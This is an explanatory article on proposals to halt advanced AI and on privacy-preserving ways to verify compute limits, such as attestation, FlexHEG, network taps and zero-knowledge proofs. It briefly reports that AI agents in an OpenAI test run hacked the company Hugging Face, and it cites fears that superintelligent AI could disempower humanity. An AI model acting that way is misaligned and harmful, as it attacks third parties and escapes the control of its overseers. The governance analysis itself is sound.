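# Do Privacy-Preserving Verification and Benefit-Sharing Answer the Critics of AI Development Halts?

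## Proposals to halt advanced AI, and the objections about surveillance and exclusion

A halt to advanced AI is an enforced stop, temporary or indefinite, to developing AI beyond a set level of capability or computing power. Most advocates want to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely. They would still let people use most of today's AI. Unlike ordinary regulation, which puts conditions on a product, a halt prohibits all developers from passing the set level, so someone has to check that they comply.

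Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the usual case for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Modern AI systems get their behaviour from billions of numerical weights set by a training process, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give a system a particular goal, or tell from them how it will act in a new situation. A superintelligent system built this way might disempower or kill humanity. Many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues argue that no government would accept such odds from, say, a nuclear plant. They add that a halt would reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so people who don't fear an AI takeover might still support it.

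On this account, a halt in one country would delay advanced AI only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover every country, and because the governments involved distrust one another, it also needs verification, which means checking that each party is doing what it declared. Critics object to both the worldwide reach and the constant checking.

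### The main proposals

The most detailed proposal to halt advanced AI is the MIRI Agreement, a model treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and all other states could join. It would control AI mainly through hardware, because hardware is easier to count than software. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

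The treaty's limits use two units, the FLOP and the H100-equivalent. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total FLOP of a training run measures how much computing went into it. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so they realistically run at about 40% of their capacity. Sixteen H100s would then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^15, operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years.

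| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI Agreement | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than 6 months |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 5 years |

Post-training is further training of an existing model, for instance to improve its reasoning. For runs in the monitored band, developers would give the treaty's technical body their code, their data and an estimate of the FLOP, and the body could pause a run if it found something alarming.

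Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the size above which the treaty would cover a cluster of chips and require its owner to move it to a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. An unmonitored cluster just within this limit would have to run continuously for five years to reach the banned amount of computation, whereas a data centre with 100,000 of the same chips would reach it in about seven hours.

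The ceiling is low by industry standards. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models considered economical, took about four and five times the limit, respectively. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing every year. Because of these algorithmic improvements, the draft also restricts some kinds of AI research. As a last resort, it permits force against facilities that are building superintelligence.

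Plan A is a gentler scheme, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is written as a story about the years to 2040, in which the American and Chinese governments agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. In the story, governments hold back improvements in algorithms, while data centre construction continues and the economy grows fast. Semafor described the plan as a pause of a couple of years in frontier development, followed by careful progress, and likened its politics to a fairy tale. The document also sketches a stricter Plan S with a much longer stop.

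*A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan that Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI co-wrote, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international bodies strong enough to keep that arrangement in place despite rivalry between states. Only after that would they turn to the science of powerful AI under human control. Miotti has since argued for a treaty on the "trust but verify" model of nuclear arms control, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026).

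The fourth proposal is national legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world.

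Unlike MIRI's treaty, which sets its limits by computing power, the American bill sets them by capability. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much wider than the usual meaning, since it includes systems that only equal people at many tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban also covers "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design a nuclear weapon. Officials can count chips from outside a building, but they have to examine a model to find out whether it deceives people, so the new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life.

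Lawmakers in Britain have a bill with the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### The surveillance objection

A rule against a kind of computation works only if someone knows where the computers are and what they are computing. The surveillance objection is that getting this information requires monitoring that extends beyond data centres. To find chips that companies have already sold, Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity-use data, short-notice inspections and whistleblower tips. Once the chips are in a monitored building, inspectors need to learn what each one does. This could expose private information, such as a hospital's analysis of patient records or a conversation that a user believes to be private.

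A halt that limits only machines leaves out AI training methods, which are ideas that researchers can carry in their heads. The MIRI Agreement therefore also restricts research, and it checks compliance partly through interviews and informants. Critics can object that this extends state surveillance from equipment to what scientists think about and whom they tell.

The objection gets stronger with time. As algorithms improve, a ban fixed at 10^24 FLOP would permit more capable systems each year. The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering its limits, but that would bring smaller machines under supervision. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the cluster limit of 16 H100s equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers, well beyond what a hobbyist could assemble. If officials cut that limit to a tenth, it would equal 5 to 16 home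 computers and would begin to cover gamers and small businesses. Miotti concedes that within a few years superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor it, and argues that governments should therefore act soon. A critic could instead conclude that the halt will either fail or spread to ordinary machines.

The last objection is repurposing, the use of a monitoring system for ends other than the one that justified building it. A government with a register of powerful computers, a right to enter the buildings that house them and some view of the work inside could use these powers against journalists or a political opposition without any new equipment. Even someone who trusts today's inspectors and thinks superintelligence is dangerous has reason to worry about who will hold these powers in twenty years.

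Scher and colleagues accept part of this objection, listing "authoritarian risk" and leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. They argue that advanced AI would itself make mass surveillance and police-state control easier, and they judge the danger to liberty greater if development continues. They also set the limits to exclude most household and personal use. Miotti adds that the largest data centres draw as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images, so finding them does not require spying on individuals. The objection is weakest against monitoring a few hundred enormous buildings and strongest against searching for small clusters and supervising research.

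Privacy-preserving verification is the most direct reply to the surveillance objection. It shows whether a computer's operator kept a rule and reveals little or nothing else about data, models or users. For example, a chip might certify that it took no part in a large training run without disclosing what it did do. If this works, an inspector can confirm compliance without reading a hospital's records. However, a chip can report only on itself, and this reply does not obviously address the part of the objection that concerns people.

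### The exclusion objection

The exclusion objection is that the countries that lead in AI would write the rules of a halt after gaining their lead. The limits in the MIRI Agreement support this objection. The treaty preserves access to current AI applications, so the owners of models far above the training ceiling could keep running and selling them, while a country without such a model could not train one. The 2025 ranking of countries would last at least as long as the halt, which the MIRI Agreement suggests may be decades.

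The same countries would supervise what remained legal. Suppose a university in Nairobi wanted to train a modest model of 10^23 FLOP on East African languages. Under the draft, it would have to use a monitored facility if its cluster exceeded sixteen chips, and it would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body would have to approve any purchase of more chips, and that body answers to a council whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that power over the agreement follows "underlying geopolitical realities". They allow for sanctions against states that stay out, and they expect the coalition to be able to suppress AI development elsewhere if necessary. Miotti counts it as an advantage that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain for chips. That control makes a halt easier to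 enforce, but it is also what those outside the group object to.

Wealthy countries share the complaint. In *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 정 (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model. MIRI's ceiling would almost certainly outlaw that model, since DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds the ceiling fourfold.

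Two facts weaken the objection but don't refute it. First, the countries and companies that lead in AI would also lose from a halt. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and the companies with the largest data centres would have the most to give up. Second, countries can lose access without a halt. Miotti recounts how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, after which the company had to disable both. It is therefore fair to compare the halt with a world in which Washington can already cut foreigners off. Still, a later president can lift an export control, and a determined country can try to build its own alternative. A treaty ban would rule out building an alternative, and lifting the ban would require two governments to agree.

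Advocates offer the excluded countries two things. The first is a place in international agencies, with shared access to computing power and approved AI systems. This responds to the complaint that other countries make the decisions and hold the technology. It also bears on the surveillance objection, because whoever receives the monitoring reports could use them for other purposes. The second is money and technical help through development funds. The model is the nuclear peaceful-use bargain, in which states give up weapons and are promised help with civilian technology. Such offers are called benefit-sharing, which means giving other countries computing resources, access to AI systems or a share of the proceeds from AI. The MIRI report does little more than remark that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage states to join.

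### The politics of late 2026

Both objections were under discussion when world leaders met at the United Nations in the week of 21 September 2026. That Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test run had hacked the AI company Hugging Face over the summer. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives a day-by-day account. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself.

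On the same day, Finland and Norway launched what people soon called the 22-country declaration. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, had 22 signatories at its launch. They came from twenty countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. They wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The declaration therefore covers both verification and exclusion, but it proposes no halt or limit on training runs. The Hague Insider's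 *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were not among the signatories.

On the Tuesday, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also told the assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States would keep its lead over China, a lead that a halt would require it to give up. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" and a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. On the Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading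 American developers, were thus asking for more coordination than their own government would accept.

The Sanders-Casar bill appeared that same Wednesday. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Republicans have since lost the midterm elections, but the bill would still need the signature of a president who opposes its purpose. Casar told reporters that some in the industry resist a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Reagan managed to negotiate with Gorbachev.

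Talks between the United States and China have made a little progress. At the end of September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). This resembles an early step in MIRI's proposed path to a treaty, in which the two powers open secure lines between senior AI officials well before they negotiate any limit on training.

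Trump has not changed his position on the limits themselves. When he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The meeting left open the dispute over American restrictions on AI chips, which both countries would count and inspect together under a halt (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

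## How a chip can prove what it did without exposing its user

Engineers have proposed several methods of privacy-preserving verification, which would let an inspector check a statement such as "this data centre runs only model M". Companies already use one of these methods, attestation, to reassure customers who don't trust the owner of the computer they rent. The others exist as designs, simulations and laboratory tests.

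### Attestation

Attestation is a signed report from a chip that lets a distant party check which software the chip loaded. It relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, starts from a device with such a pair of keys built in and a vendor certificate authenticating them.

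Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate, signed with its own key, that the chip is genuine.
2. When the chip powers on, a program in its read-only memory starts first. It hashes the next program before handing over to it, and the same happens at each later stage, through the firmware and the operating system.
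3. The chip combines each new hash with the earlier ones in a protected register: new value = hash(old value, hash of the new program). Software can add to this register but cannot rewrite it, so the final value depends on every program loaded and on their order.
4. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number, the register's value and its firmware versions into a report, and signs the report with a key that the fused key certifies.
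5. The inspector checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer, and looks for the random number, which rules out an old report. Then the inspector compares the register's value with the one that approved software would produce.

The report contains nothing about the user. A hospital and a student who run the same program on the same type of chip get the same register value. Anyone who wants to enforce a rule therefore writes it into the program, which might accept only one set of model weights, pass every request through a safety filter, or count the computing it uses. The report shows that this program, not an altered copy, started on the chip. Gloria Z argues that regulators then don't need to collect users' chats, and that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

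The inspector must know which program a hash stands for. Developers can publish their source code and the exact tools for building it, so anyone can build the program and compare hashes. Few do this fully today, and it is harder for AI companies, whose software is complex and mostly secret.

### Encrypted memory

Attestation alone would not hide data from the operator, whoever runs the machine. Ordinary cloud computers encrypt data on disks and on the network but decrypt it for processing. The hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can then read it from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that hides data from the operator and can attest to the code it runs. In the common design, the chip generates an encryption key at start-up and keeps it in registers that no software can read. It encrypts whatever leaves the processor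 for the separate memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor still allocates memory to programs but can read only encrypted data there.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a prototype that combines attestation and encrypted memory to run an encrypted AI model on sample health data. A rented virtual machine starts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and sends its attestation report to a checking service. A key server releases the model's decryption key only if the report satisfies the owner's policy, so a machine with altered software does not receive it. Once the virtual machine has the key, it decrypts the model inside the TEE.

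Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), where this technology is younger. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia has supported it in hardware since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Customers can switch it on without changing their applications, although Nvidia keeps parts of the system proprietary and undocumented. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for private AI services that work this way. The app on a user's phone checks the attestation before it sends a prompt, and Gloria Z points out that an inspector could do much the same for every machine in a data centre. However, these services mainly protect users from a dishonest company. A treaty inspector would face a state that owns the building and may have influence over the chip's maker, so the state could attempt attacks that the commercial designs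 don't try to stop.

### FlexHEG

An attestation report shows which program started, but a limit on training applies to the total computing that thousands of chips do over weeks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra hardware, called FlexHEG, for verifying such limits. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small guard processor (the paper's term is "guarantee processor"). Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the guard processor, which could count operations, encrypt data and sign statements. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys, so the device could no longer sign anything. The same circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

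Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 such chips. Each guard processor counts its chip's operations and sends the count, encrypted and signed, to one of the others. That processor adds up the counts and, if the total is below the limit of 10^24 FLOP, signs a statement that the run stayed below the limit. The inspector receives the statement but not the total, the model's design or the training data.

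The same hardware could certify a chip's approximate location, or run an agreed test on a model and release only the result. It could also enforce rules, such as by stopping a large training run that has no valid licence. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could have the power to change those rules. Changeable rules let a treaty keep up with the technology, but they also add to the fear that governments will one day change them for other purposes. Guard processors might require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none came. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that every party can search it for backdoors.

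*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a chip's enclosure must be stronger to guarantee what the chip will do in future than to verify what it has already done. An enclosure that shows visible traces of tampering is enough for verification. A guarantee requires one that disables the chip before an attacker gets in, because visible traces would not deter a government that openly leaves a treaty.

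Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guard processors to all leading AI chip designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. These figures depend on chip purchases continuing to grow exponentially at the recent rate, so that new chips soon outnumber old ones. A halt would probably slow those purchases, and older chips would then remain useful for longer.

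A faster option is to attach guard processors to existing machines, for example in place of the network card, which already handles data travelling between machines, but attackers could more easily separate such an add-on from its chip. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use from outside the chip, and they hoped for large-scale deployment of FlexHEG by 2027. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nevertheless describes FlexHEGs as conceptual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists for a related idea, which would require several parties to each approve a training run with a cryptographic key.

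### Hashed logs and recomputation

Financial auditors check that a company's books are complete and then examine a sample of the transactions. Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies this principle to AI chips already in use. For every workload, the operator records which model ran, its input and its output. The inspector gets only a commitment to each record, a hash that fixes the content without revealing it.

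Operators can also commit to millions of records at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree for this. A computer hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove later that a record was in the set, the operator shows that record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. A million records require 20 such hashes, and the other records stay hidden.

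The inspector picks records at random, and the operator must supply the originals to a secure site, where computers rerun the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a set of trusted execution environments (TEEs) as the secure site. It splits training and inference into blocks that the TEEs can recompute separately, so checks on a long training run can proceed in parallel. Cankaya does not rely on any single make of chip and proposes a sealed room in the operator's building. The room would hold at least three small clusters, with one trusted by the operator, one trusted by the inspector and one from a third party. All three rerun the same records, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The equipment might fit into three server racks.

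Even the inspector's own cluster needs fast commercial chips, which someone may have tampered with. A simple control computer therefore gives these chips the input but not the output that the operator claimed, so they can return a matching answer only by doing the calculation.

A small sample is enough to catch systematic cheating. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 0.1% false records, 300 checks expose the operator 26% of the time and 3,000 checks 95% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. An operator who falsifies 0.01% of the records has a 26% risk of being caught in a day of 3,000 checks, and a risk above 99.9% if the checks continue at that rate for a month. This matters because Cankaya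 expects a state that has signed a treaty to cheat only if it can do so secretly.

Recomputation works best if it gives exactly the same result, but AI chips are known for producing slightly different ones. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions changes the last digits. That order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the machine processes together. An inspector who accepts near matches leaves the operator room to hide messages in the differences.

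In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether this variation is random. With the same type of chip, software, settings and batch size, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, except in certain routines for compressed models, where partial sums arrive in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100) on an ordinary processor. It predicted their results bit for bit, in tests that included a full pass through the 36 layers of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model. An inspector therefore doesn't need the operator's type of chip to check a record exactly. The operator would have to log one extra number per step, the batch size, whereas an earlier remedy slowed the machines by about 20%. The program is still a proof of concept, and its speed on large models will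 determine how many records an inspector can check.

### Network taps, power readings and memory wipes

An operator could still leave a workload out of the log, but network taps produce a record that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the data that pass through and send the hashes to the inspector.

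The operator needs to be sure that the inspector's device sends only the hashes. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, copies the light in the cable and gives the operator a duplicate of everything sent to the inspector. The operator recalculates the hashes and checks them against the duplicate. Neither side then has to trust a processor that the other side made, and both can inspect the splitter under a microscope.

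The device also removes some ways to hide messages in network traffic. Every packet has a header containing a few arbitrary numbers, which an operator could use to carry a message. The device overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

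So far this device exists as a design and a simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The parts are familiar. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, for example, captures its trading traffic in Frankfurt with 60 tapping devices. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit taps to any AI data centre, either at its outer boundary or between the machines inside.

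Power meters offer a rougher check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes estimating a data centre's total computing from its electricity use and comparing the estimate with the declared workloads. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the estimate, the inspector asks about the rest. Training and inference also produce different patterns in power readings. Cankaya's working draft describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used power, temperature, memory and clock-speed data to tell training from inference and to classify models by size.

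Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes small users. They think operators could probably get around both the security features in chips and the attached devices until research advances considerably.

Inspectors may also want proof that a machine has kept nothing from an earlier, undeclared job. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, tests one method. The machine fills its whole memory with numbers calculated from a random seed. The inspector then asks for a few of them, and the machine must return them within about a millisecond. An operator who had kept other data in memory would lack some of the numbers and could not recalculate them in time. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, the program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory. Measurements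 on a server with Nvidia H200 chips suggest that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours if its much slower disks were included.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. In AI, the statement might be that a model with a given fingerprint, run on an input the operator keeps secret, produced an output with another given fingerprint. The inspector needs no sealed room, because the model, input and output never enter a device the inspector controls.

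*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The operator rewrites the model's arithmetic as a long list of equations and commits to the numbers in them. Most of a neural network's computation consists of large sums. A procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the inspector sends a random number and the operator must reply with a simple formula that fits the earlier replies. An operator who started from a false total would almost certainly fail.

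Checking a proof takes the inspector between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. Producing it is slow, because it has to cover every intermediate number in the calculation, and because many of these systems use 256-bit integers where AI chips work with 8 or 16 bits. For a single training step on a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), the proving software uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. Xia and colleagues collected these costs, which come from different hardware and settings and allow only a rough comparison:

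| What the operator proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens (word pieces) | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| Generated text | 270 million | About 1 minute for 86 tokens | Server without GPUs |
| Generated text | 31 billion | About 1 second for 53 tokens | One H100 |
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself | One A100 |
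| That a trained model reaches a claimed score | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One A100 |

The figure for the 31-billion-parameter model comes from a blog post by the vendor Attestable. Its proof is about 20 times faster per token than the 803-second proof, even though the model is larger. If other groups get similar speeds, operators could attach a proof to every answer a model gives.

Even the slower proofs are useful when only a sample of requests is checked. At 803 seconds each, one GPU produces about 108 proofs a day. In an example from Cankaya's working draft, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serves 17 billion requests a day and sets aside 100 of the GPUs, or 0.05%, for proofs. Those 100 GPUs would check one request in 1.6 million. If no proof failed in a day, that would still show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya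 expects each proof to take ten times as much GPU time, so the same assurance would require 1,000 GPUs.

Proofs about a complete training run are further from practical use. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They propose avoiding most of this cost by combining proofs with hashed logs. The company would commit to its data, starting weights and training method in advance, publish hashes of intermediate results as it trains, and later prove only a random sample of the steps. Network taps would guard against invented logs.

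By its own estimate, the proposal would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100s. The other figures are estimates, and a working demonstration would take about three years. The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each word. Many of today's strongest systems use these techniques. A treaty could not rely on the proposal in its present form for frontier training.

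### The designs compared

| Design | What the inspector sees | New chips needed? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with encrypted memory | Fingerprint of the loaded software, the chip's identity and firmware versions | No, for Nvidia chips since the H100 generation | In commercial use, but with weaker opponents in mind |
| FlexHEG | Agreed statements, such as "below 10^24 FLOP" | Yes for the strongest version; others attach to existing machines | Concept; roughly 4 to 8 years for the built-in version |
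| Hashed logs with recomputation | Hashes, and a verdict on each sample | No | Exact recomputation works on a small model; nobody has built the full system |
| Network taps | Hashes of all traffic in and out | No | Design and simulation |
| Power readings | Electricity use over time | No | Meters exist; the link from power to computing needs research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether the statement is true, and in some systems the model's structure or rough size | No | Usable for samples of inference; about three years to a demonstration for training |

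Attestation protects users from the operator, but everyone has to trust the few companies that make the chips and hold the master keys. Taps and recomputation avoid that trust, but the operator has to keep all the traffic that the taps have hashed, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the treaty requires, because the inspector may ask for any part of it later. A chat service that now deletes conversations after a month would have to archive them for years. The inspector would never see this archive, but hackers, courts and the operator's own government might want to see it.

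### An example: a data centre that runs only an approved model

Suppose a company declares that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs only answers requests with model M, which the treaty's technical body has approved. The company has registered the hash of M's weights. Inspectors have visited the building, counted the chips and installed network taps, and guards watch for extra cables.

A doctor asks the service to summarise a patient's notes. The tap hashes the request on its way in and the summary on its way out, and the inspector stores the two hashes. At the rate Cankaya assumes, 10,000 GPUs would answer about 850 million requests a day. If the inspector samples 3,000 of them, the doctor's request has about a 1 in 280,000 chance of being included.

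If it is, the company sends the notes, the summary and the model to the sealed room. The three clusters there check that the files match the stored hashes and that the weights match the registered hash. Then they rerun the request and compare the summaries. The inspector receives a message that the sample complied.

If all 3,000 samples from a day comply, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of that day's records were false. If requests take similar amounts of computing, those false records could account for the work of at most ten GPUs. Running at 40% of capacity, ten GPUs would take about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI Agreement bans training. This calculation covers only work whose results leave through the taps, so computing that stays hidden inside the building needs other safeguards.

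| Information | Does the inspector learn it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Yes | Inspectors have visited the building and installed equipment there |
| Amount of computing | Roughly | They know the number of chips and can read the power meters |
| Model fingerprint | Yes | The company registered the hash of the weights |
| Whether the company kept the rule | Yes, with a known margin of error | The clusters report a verdict on each sample |
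| Prompts and outputs | No | Only hashes and verdicts leave the building |
| Weights | No | Nobody can calculate them from the hash |
| Users' identities | No | Account details stay with the company, like the rest of the traffic |

This division holds for a rule about which model runs. Cankaya's draft would also allow rules about what people use a model for. To enforce those, AI programs in the sealed room would read the sampled conversations to look for forbidden uses. Software acting for a foreign government would judge the doctor's request, although no human inspector would see it.

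Privacy also depends on the samples passing, because investigators may need to see more than a pass-or-fail result to explain a failure. A failed match might mean the company secretly ran another model, but it might equally come from a faulty chip or a wrong entry in the log. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to follow until they can attribute the failure to error or cheating.

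## What attestation can miss or leak

Attestation, a chip's signed report of what software it loaded, can miss a banned training run, which defeats the halt. A system built on attestation can also defeat the privacy argument by exposing data that should stay hidden. Some remedies for missed runs make this exposure more likely.

### Work that no report covers

A data centre's owner can split one computer into several virtual machines, each of which runs like a separate computer. An attestation report describes only one of them. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor, the software that does the splitting, could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) hide virtual machines from each other as well as from the operator, so the compliant one cannot detect the other. An inspector could therefore have valid reports from every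 computer and still not know about some of the work running on them.

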